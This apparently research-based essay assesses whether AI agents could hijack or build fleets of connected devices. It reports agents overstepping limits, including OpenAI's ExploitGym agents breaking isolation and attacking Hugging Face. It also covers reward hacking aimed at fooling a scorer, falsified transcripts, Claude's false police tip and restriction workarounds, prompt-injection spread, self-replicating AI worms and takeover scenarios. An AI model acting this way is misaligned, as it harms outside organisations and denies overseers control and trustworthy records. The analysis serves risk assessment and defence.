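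Such a text would spread like Mirai, and the same kind of threshold applies. If each hijacked agent passes the text to *m* others, and each of those obeys it with probability *p*, the outbreak grows only if *mp* is greater than 1. At GPT-6 Sol's average failure rate of 2.87%, each hijacked agent would have to pass the text to about 35 others. An agent that answers one email at a time won't reach that many, but one that posts to a company-wide channel could. Some texts may also work much better than average, and an attacker would choose one of those.

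*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of a shared weakness. When a user asks an agent to fetch a popular piece of software by name, the model sometimes makes up a wrong address, and different models tend to make up the same ones. An attacker who controls the content at such an address can therefore reach many agents without contacting any of them, because the agents fetch it themselves. The researchers call this HalluSquatting, after the "hallucinations" of language models.

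The researchers tested nine products, running each combination of product and model 10 or 20 times. Coding assistants fetched the planted resource and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of runs, and personal assistants did so in 40% to 100%. The researchers told the companies before publishing and withheld details that others could copy. The models they used, such as GPT-5.4 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were several months old by the end of 2026.

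This brings the *c* defined earlier for botnets, the extra work for each additional device, close to zero. As with Mirai's factory passwords, one discovery works on a whole class of targets. The planted resource can also be a weak point for the attacker, because no more agents will pick it up if its host website removes it. Removing it doesn't free computers that have already run it.

Copies of one model tend to fail together, so an average failure rate of 2.87% could come from a few planted messages that hijack a great many of the agents that read them, and many messages that hijack almost none, rather than from every message hijacking about 3%. An attacker can look for one of those few effective messages in private, on an ordinary account, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulation before it approached the live vending machine.

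### From laboratory robots to a fleet

No public case shows an outsider using an injection to command a large number of physical devices. The demonstrations so far fall far short of that. Nassi and colleagues opened the windows of one apartment. The largest group of robots had three members and existed only in software. The Binghamton arm threatened a toy. The agents in the tests by Spira and colleagues ran on computers, so the botnet in their title is a prediction.

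Researchers have shown in a commercial product that planted text can make an agent operate real actuators. They have also shown that an injection can pass from one agent to another, and that one planted resource can affect several different products. Those two results involved only data, simulations or ordinary computers. It is still an inference that these steps would work together against an agent with authority over a fleet.

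The Viasat and Stryker intrusions showed that management systems carry out harmful commands on tens of thousands of machines when the commands come from an account with the right permissions. A hijacked agent would be using such an account, so the last step of the attack, from the agent to the devices, needs the least new evidence. It is less certain that the agent would obey the planted text in the earlier step.

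Fleet agents may be harder to take over than the assistants in these studies. A company that puts an agent in charge of forty buildings can choose what the agent reads, watch it more closely than a family watches its phone, and require approval for drastic actions. But an outsider has more to gain from controlling such an agent and would try harder.

Exposure to prompt injection depends mainly on whether outsiders can get text to the agent. A scheduler that runs the heating in forty office blocks can't follow instructions hidden in text, but it becomes vulnerable once the company connects it to a language model that reads tenants' messages.

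## Agents that exceed their instructions with no attacker involved

An agent that never reads an outsider's text can still act against its principals, because it may be misaligned or mistaken. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported agents that did things nobody had asked for, and some of those actions affected other organisations. These agents all worked on computers and websites and didn't control physical equipment, so applying the reports to device fleets is an inference.

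### Seven hundred agents attack an unrelated company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed before release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some turned out to be impossible.

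OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. By exploiting weaknesses in software they shared, the agents contacted each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, though many of those probably never came across the others' messages.

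Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This is an elaborate form of *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns its score in a way that its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the older example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The agents' attack in July gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag.

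Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the problem. One noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Another judged the next step unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused and left. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agents that recognised the problem and continued were misaligned rather than mistaken.

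The agents' coordination also matters for device fleets. OpenAI had set the agents up as separate workers, but they partly organised themselves into one group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and when another asked the group to hold off, agents waited for its signal, although some agents ignored requests to pause. A company that divides a fleet among many agents to keep any single failure small would lose some of that protection if its agents coordinated in the same way.

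The three investigators had good access but spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also researched how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An operator who wants to know why a fleet agent misbehaved may therefore need a log that the agent can't edit.

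OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for others in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly two days later.

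OpenAI then paused some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also teaching its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. After the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That limit may be short enough for a research laboratory but too long for a device fleet. In the Viasat case, the attackers took modems offline across much of Europe in about 45 minutes.

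### A false tip to the police

Models in ExploitGym are told to break into software, so their break-in may not be surprising. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a more mundane task. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

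The false tip did little harm, but only because the website's spam filter, which Anthropic had nothing to do with, kept it from being forwarded. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

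According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms.

A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer thought of. If the building operator forbids its agent from turning off the heating, the agent can still set every thermostat to 3 degrees. A list of permitted actions is safer because people soon notice if it permits too little, as with the rules on makers' servers.

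It is hard to say whether Haiku was misaligned or mistaken. It made up a memory of seeing someone, which looks like a lie, but it may have treated the page as an exercise and not considered that a detective might read the answer.

Most of the other cases in the report are easier to interpret. Anthropic groups them under "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For example, Claude accessed paywalled data and used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models.

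A stronger model had a more serious effect in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

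Models in such tests may act as they do partly because they believe that everything they touch is simulated, but that belief can't fully explain the behaviour. In its assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

### Teams in which nobody checks

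Companies often split a job among several agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks for a consultancy and a software business. The teams achieved business goals better but were less aligned, even though each member had the usual safety training.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause, again using consulting and software tasks. They traced much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because another member might deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. Agents in teams checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

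Suppose the building operator uses three agents. One reads the weather forecast, another plans the heating, and the last sends the commands. The forecasting agent reports a hard frost. The planning agent schedules a weekend shutdown to save money and leaves it to the commanding agent to check for frost. The commanding agent assumes the plan already allows for the weather and shuts the heating down. The pipes freeze, although each agent has done its own job. A single agent would have had both the forecast and the planned shutdown.

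Group chats and mutual critique among the agents did not reliably help in the study. Naming one agent as the safety lead worked better, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Naumov and Tao, who concluded that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent the problem.

In a device fleet, that remedy is risky because an agent with authority over everything can do the most damage if it is hijacked or makes a mistake. The operator could avoid some of that risk by letting the safety lead refuse commands but not send any. A faulty safety lead could then still let a bad command through or block a good one, such as an order to turn the heating back on, but it couldn't shut off forty blocks by itself.

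### Telling misalignment from error

Suppose the operator tells its agent to cut one building's electricity use from 1,000 to 800 kilowatt-hours a day without affecting tenants. The agent turns off lights and screens in empty rooms, which saves 120 kilowatt-hours, but it still has to save another 80. On the second floor, a medical supplier keeps medicines in 40 fridges, which each use 2 kilowatt-hours a day and are plugged into sockets that the agent can control. The agent turns off the sockets, which brings the building's metered use down to 800 kilowatt-hours but spoils the medicines.

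The agent made an error if the building's records listed only "sockets, second floor" and it assumed the fridges held drinks. But if the records said "medicine fridges" and it turned them off anyway because only the meter reading counted towards its target, it was misaligned.

A mistaken agent and a misaligned one can send the same commands and produce the same meter reading. The operator can tell them apart by correcting the records and running the same task again in a simulation. If the agent was mistaken, it now leaves the fridges on. A misaligned agent had the right information all along, so it turns them off again unless it recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

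The remedies differ too. Better records prevent the error, just as Viasat might have learned from them that a wind farm relied on its modems. They don't fix the misalignment, so the operator has to change the target or the agent. Taking the fridges off the agent's list of devices works in both cases. If the operator had asked for 800 kilowatt-hours and never mentioned the tenants, the problem would be partly due to the target itself.

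An energy target also steers the agent towards the devices that matter most. Turning off an idle screen saves almost nothing, while fridges, servers and ventilation offer some of the largest savings because people depend on them running day and night. An agent that ranks devices by electricity use will reach them early.

Plain errors can also affect far more than one floor. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which someone asked the model to end one evaluation and it ended all users' evaluations. The thermostat agent that picked the wrong group of buildings made the same kind of error. People also make such errors without AI, as the CrowdStrike update showed.

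### From websites to device fleets

The argument that these incidents are relevant to fleets has four steps:

1. Agents that command devices run on the same kinds of models as the agents in these incidents, and sometimes on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, is now on public sale.
2. They also use the same kinds of tools. Whether an agent submits a web form or turns off a heater, it sends a short request that other software carries out.
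3. An agent that oversteps its instructions on a website may therefore do so with devices.
4. With devices, the consequences are physical, and one command can reach the whole fleet.

Step 3 is the weakest, because a model's behaviour depends a great deal on its task and its safeguards.

OpenAI ran the July test without protections that its customers get. It later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they are good evidence that the July behaviour is not typical of its products.

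The benefit to a fleet depends on the starting rate and on how often the agent acts. If an agent oversteps in one decision in 100, a hundredfold reduction makes that one in 10,000. An agent that makes a decision every minute makes about 10,000 a week, so it would still overstep about once a week. The starting rate is invented, but the reduced rate is similar to a published upper limit. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, or one in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, and many of those cases were probably trivial.

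A building operator may not get the full reduction either, because some of OpenAI's protections are in the instructions and software around the model. An operator that connects the model to its own heating system has to supply much of this itself, and may do it less well.

Ordinary work also gives an agent fewer reasons to misbehave than a hacking test does. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its earlier security incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. In those incidents the model stuck to its exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. But an agent in charge of a fleet can cause harm without attacking anything, because it already has the login and can turn off the fridges as easily as the lights.

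Agents also misbehave outside tests. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, and METR believes that most of them occurred during real use. The catalogue doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many failures stayed private. A building operator whose agent turned off devices on the wrong floor, for example, might fix the problem and tell no one.

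The July agents were pursuing a score, not trying to damage Hugging Face, which is somewhat reassuring. An agent with a target also has no reason to go further once it has met that target. When the meter shows 800, the operator's agent can leave the other devices on, whereas a hijacker might want all of them off.

But an agent can also do damage as a side effect. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents put so much load on an internal service that it stopped working. The agents needed that service to install software, so the outage didn't help them. The spoiled medicines would be the same kind of side effect, because the agent's score depends on the meter, which doesn't measure the medicines' condition.

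The limit on damage also disappears when an agent can't reach its target. During the attack, 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. If the operator asked for 500 kilowatt-hours in a cold week, its agent might turn off one device after another and still fall short. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible. An operator could help by accepting "this can't be done" as a successful answer.

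## Whether AI agents could build and run a botnet themselves

The building operator gave its agent the login to the heating and the sockets. The contested half of premise 2 is whether an agent could gain command of devices that nobody gave it access to. Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning is a bold version of the claim that it could.

### What the warning claims

Amodei (2026) discussed the attack on Hugging Face in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that if alignment doesn't improve, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave no probability for this scenario, and used it to argue that AI companies should slow down.

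A swarm would have to manage five things:

1. find weaknesses in other people's machines;
2. spread from one machine to the next;
3. coordinate the machines it holds;
4. pay for or steal the computing power its models need;
5. survive attempts to remove it.

RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, had already divided the problem in a similar way. Its 86 tasks test whether a model can obtain resources, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), install itself on new machines and stay there. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components.

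Amodei's essay doesn't go through such steps, and Greg Notch objected to this when he asked for the predicates. Rob T. Lee's objection concerns computing power, and Numa Dhamani's point about the internet's variety concerns spreading. Dhamani also told Sabin that the more useful question is "what 'take over' means operationally". Literally, it means commanding nearly every connected machine, but it could also mean holding enough of them to disrupt services that most people use, as the attack on Dyn did for a few hours in 2016. Premise 2 requires much less than either, only that an agent can take command of one large fleet.

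Some security professionals agreed with Amodei, though they mostly defended the weaker reading. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making adequate decisions very quickly could cause meaningful disruption.

### Breaking into a defended network

The best evidence on whether AI agents can find weaknesses comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's test attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

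GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

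In these tests, AISI set the goal and the AI made the decisions itself, but the conditions were favourable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

A company network is also a harder target than most home devices. Mirai got into hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers just by trying factory passwords. Agents that can break into a hardened network are probably skilled enough to break into a neglected TV box.

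AI agents can also find new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top category, Elite. Defenders benefit from the same skill. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many devices use. But a patch helps only if it reaches the device, and many cheap devices never receive one.

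Amodei's timetable depends on how fast this skill grows. AISI tracks the skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in hours of a human expert's work. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have beaten that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks would become 2.4 times as long in six months and almost six times as long in a year. The trend can't confirm Amodei's date, because nobody knows how many hours of expert work taking over the internet would require.

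### Spreading to machines of many kinds

A conventional worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, carries a fixed set of attacks. Dhamani's point about variety holds against such a worm, since a machine without the right flaw is safe from it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm whose AI model instead examines each machine and works out an attack for it.

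The worm ran 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and IoT devices. On average it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, because it could read public warnings about them.

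Here too the AI made the decisions, and variety among the machines protected them less than it would have against a conventional worm. However, the researchers had put common weaknesses into every part of the network and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The 2026 analysis *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* fairly calls the result stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

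Adapting to each machine is also slow. The worm reached 20 machines in a week, though on a tiny network, whereas Mirai infected tens of thousands in its first day.

### Why a small device doesn't need its own model

The constraint Lee describes is strongest for attackers who use a commercial model, because the provider can cut them off. Attackers can avoid this by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, but they have to pay for the computers to run it.

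Most infected devices can't supply that computing power. A model compressed to four bits per parameter needs half a gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs* describes a $10 chip that runs a model with 28.9 million parameters, which is enough to write very simple stories. A computer with 4 gigabytes of memory can run a model with a billion parameters. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested one at home and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

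Larger models need several such machines at once. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study behind the warning about TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran a model with 26 billion parameters split across 15 boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. The largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and only data centres can run those.

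A server with a good graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models, can run a capable open-weight model by itself. The infected cameras then only have to receive orders and carry them out, as Mirai's did without any AI. Guan and colleagues' worm worked this way. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there, and that copy did the reasoning for infected devices not powerful enough to run one. The worm ran on stolen computing power, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

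The number of devices one server can direct depends on how many separate decisions they need. Suppose a server makes one decision every ten seconds. If each device needs its own decision once an hour, the server can direct 360 devices. If all the devices follow the same command, a single decision can direct a million of them.

The formula for infecting devices, *F* + *cN*, shows the same thing about building the fleet. An agent that works out how to break into each device separately adds its computing bill to *c*. At $168 per break-in, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, breaking into 10,000 separate networks would cost $1.68 million. If the agent instead finds one flaw that the devices share and writes ordinary malware to exploit it, it adds the bill for its reasoning only once, to *F*, and *c* stays as low as it was for Mirai.

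The constraint Lee describes therefore limits a swarm that uses AI reasoning on every device, the kind Amodei described, much more than it limits an agent that writes conventional malware and gives occasional orders.

Model providers' safeguards have also become less of a constraint on attackers. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that a number of attackers switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. These models are cheap. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token network test cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

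Open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on AISI's earlier simulated network. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open model would break into it around June 2027, within Amodei's period. But AISI warned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

### What AI does in botnets that criminals run

Criminals have started to use AI in botnets, but reports of an "AI botnet" can mean that AI wrote the code, that it helps the operator with each task, or that it decides what the botnet does.

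Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the source code of the IoT botnet TuxBot v3 and found that its developer had relied on a language model for much of it. The developer had left in the model's safety disclaimer and some of its reasoning. About 70% of the framework worked, including the core functions for infecting devices and launching flood attacks. Unit 42 traced most of the faults to AI-written code that nobody had checked, and it thinks corrected versions very probably exist. The AI made no decisions once the malware was running, and a device infected with TuxBot behaves like one infected with Mirai.

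The operators of the Carbonato botnet use AI to help run it. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) reports findings by the security company ThreatDown. An ordinary script spreads the malware among badly secured servers and installs a freely available AI agent on each. A person sends the agent a task through the messaging app Telegram, a language model running elsewhere writes the commands, and the agent runs them.

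Carbonato's model doesn't run on the infected servers, so a provider could in principle cut it off. But the agent has standing instructions to look first for passwords and for the keys that customers use to pay for AI services. With enough stolen keys, the operators can run their models at other people's expense. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models as one reason attacks have become cheaper.

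QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet whose top targets are exposed AI servers. XLab calls NadMesh autonomous, but the automation it describes is a scanner that works through built-in address ranges, which doesn't require AI. Exposed AI servers would still be useful to a swarm of AI agents that had to steal its computing power.

In a few cases, AI makes decisions during an attack. SecurityWeek mentions a Windows botnet that uses xAI's model Grok to choose from a preset list of actions that keep the malware installed. In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks described a campaign, which it linked to an attacker in China, in which a DeepSeek model listed targets, found tools and launched attacks without human intervention. That campaign used an open-weight model against real victims, but it was not a botnet.

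| Case | What the AI did | What people decided | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuxBot v3 | Wrote much of the code | Everything after that | Criminal IoT botnet |
| Carbonato | Writes the commands for each task | Which tasks to do | Infected servers |
| Windows botnet using Grok | Picks from preset actions | What is on the list | Infected computers |
| DeepSeek campaign | Listed targets and launched attacks | The aim of the campaign | Real victims |
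| Guan and colleagues' worm | Planned each attack and copied itself | To build and release it | Laboratory network |
| AISI's Zero Energy tests | Planned and carried out the break-in | The goal | Simulated company |

AI agents have had the most freedom in laboratory experiments. In the criminal botnets reported so far, AI has written code, carried out single tasks or chosen from a short list of options. Criminals who let an AI run more of a botnet might not advertise it, so public reports could lag behind what criminals are doing.

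### Staying in control and surviving removal

Botnet operators have long had to coordinate their devices, and they have learned to make millions of them act together. The July agents at OpenAI also organised themselves, using channels they had found on software they shared. To do the same across the internet, a swarm of agents would need channels that defenders can't easily cut.

A single control server keeps the devices coordinated, but the police can seize it. Independent copies of an agent, each with its own model, have no central server to seize. Zhou and Freeman consider this the main danger of a model that spreads across household devices. But copies that take no orders may also start to act differently from one another, as some of the July agents did when they refused to go on. A million such copies would be a serious nuisance, but they would not necessarily give one authority control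 over a million devices, which premise 1 requires.

Anthropic tested whether an AI worm could spread across eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, while smaller models completed single steps but could not combine them. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a TV box, but based on past trends, the researchers expect a small model to match it by the end of 2026.

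Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound because of the missing logins, and they say that no full replicator exists yet. Kurtzer is right that the test can't show how well a worm would do against secured devices. But it does show that a model can install a working copy of itself once it has access to a machine, which had been one of the harder steps.

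Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to double in days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about 60 days to go from one device to a million, which requires 20 doublings. At Mirai's initial pace, 20 doublings would take 25 hours.

Slow growth makes removal far more effective. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 23% of its size per day, compounded continuously. If defenders and restarts together removed each copy about four days after it arrived, on top of any losses already in the estimate, losses would exceed growth and the worm would die out. Stopping Mirai in its first hours would have required removing each infection in under two hours. Restarting devices did little against Mirai, but it could stop a slow AI worm if the worm can't survive a restart and somebody notices it while it is small.

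The standard defences also work against a faster worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists four ways to interrupt the spread of Guan and colleagues' worm: dividing networks into sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching. Patching a single flaw does less than it would against a conventional worm, because the AI can look for another way in.

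### A few suppliers in place of the whole internet

The best reply to Dhamani is that a swarm wouldn't need to infect machines one by one. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have global impact by compromising just a few widely used software providers. He thinks persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today".

Variety among machines gives little protection against an attacker who breaks into a software supplier, because the supplier has already made its software work on all its customers' machines, as CrowdStrike had before its faulty update. Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since one break-in takes the same amount however many customers the supplier has. Researchers at the security company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could take over people's WeChat accounts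 and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The worm could spread widely because its targets all used the same app.

Agents have shown some tendency to attack suppliers, at least in simulations. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software or services they already trust.

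For device fleets, Madduluri's route runs through the management system. AISI's test resembles the first half of the Viasat attack, in which the intruders moved through a company's network. Zero Energy tested only the network, so extending the result to the company's devices is an inference. The second half of the Viasat attack, against the devices, required little more than the management network's own commands.

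This reply supports the claim of great damage better than the claim of a persistent takeover. A compromised supplier gives access only to its own customers, and if it still controls its own systems, it can shut the intruder out at a single point. The swarm would have to keep control of many suppliers at once to control nearly the entire internet. To disable a fleet, however, an attacker needs control of it for less than an hour.

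### Who would set the goal

People set the goal in every criminal case above and in both worm experiments. In Amodei's scenario, agents start an attack nobody asked for. The evidence for that is thinner and comes mainly from simulations such as AISI's and from the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents already had a hacking task and ran without the usual protections.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on who has the idea of building a botnet, because a criminal can tell an agent to do it. If the allegations about Kimwolf's young operators are right, the agent wouldn't need exceptional ability to do what they did.

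## When the combined effect of many devices becomes dangerous

A fleet can do only what its devices can do, whether a criminal or a misaligned agent gives the order. Premise 4 is that the combined physical effect of many devices can far exceed that of one. This is obvious when the harm adds up across devices, since breaking 10,000 boilers is worse than breaking one. It is more worrying if devices acting together can cause a kind of harm, such as a regional power cut, that none of them could cause alone even on a small scale.

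### Additive and system-wide harm

If an intruder watches *N* households through their robot vacuums and each household suffers harm *h*, the total harm is *N* × *h*. Harm from broken equipment adds up the same way. The ten-thousandth device adds about as much harm as the first, and the victims are the owners and the people who rely on them.

System-wide harm appears only when devices share something with limited spare capacity, such as a power grid, a road network or a supplier. Suppose *N* heaters switch on at once, each adding *e* kilowatts of demand, and the grid can absorb a sudden rise of *R* kilowatts. While *Ne* stays well below *R*, the grid absorbs the extra demand. Once *Ne* exceeds *R*, people start to lose power, including people who have no heater in the fleet. A fleet large enough to exceed the spare capacity can therefore do far more harm than its size would suggest.

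The 2016 attack on Dyn did system-wide harm in this sense. The cameras and routers overwhelmed one supplier, and people who owned none of the devices couldn't reach Netflix.

The same devices can do both kinds of harm. If the building operator's agent turns off 10,000 thermostats in a hard frost, pipes burst in individual buildings, but if it turns all the heating on at once, the combined load falls on a grid that the whole region uses.

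Limiting fleet size also affects the two kinds of harm differently. Halving a fleet halves the additive harm, but it can prevent system-wide harm entirely if the shared system can absorb the effect of the remaining devices. This is one reason to divide a fleet into cells, though doing so helps only if nothing else, such as a shared price forecast, makes the cells all act at the same moment.

### Heaters and air conditioners on the power grid

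A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Its frequency, 60 cycles per second in North America, shows how closely they match. When demand jumps, the frequency drops, and automatic controls make power stations produce more. If the frequency drops too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, asked what would happen if somebody assembled a botnet of air conditioners, heaters and other devices that use a lot of power, and used it to change demand suddenly. They tested five versions of this attack on computer models of real grids. Some caused local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In one simulation, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a simplified model of the western North American grid. In another, a 1% rise set off a cascade in a model of the Polish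 grid, in which 263 lines failed and 86% of the load was affected. (In a cascade, a line that shuts down pushes its power onto other lines, which may then overload as well.)

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the earlier attacks in a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 junctions, but could not produce a blackout.

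The two papers differ mainly in how they treat the grid's automatic protections. When the frequency falls below a set level, a real grid cuts off preselected blocks of customers, sparing places such as hospitals, until demand matches supply again. Engineers call this *load shedding*. Soltan and colleagues left it out of their frequency simulation, so nothing stopped the frequency from falling far enough to disconnect the generators. Their simulation of the lines also didn't model how long an overloaded line can run before its protection shuts it down. Huang and colleagues included both protections in one model, in which frequency and line loads affect each other.

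| Sudden rise in demand | Result in Huang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|
| 1% | No generator, line or customer lost |
| 10% | Some customers cut off automatically, but no cascade of line failures |
| 30% | A quarter of the load cut off and the grid under strain, but no system-wide blackout |

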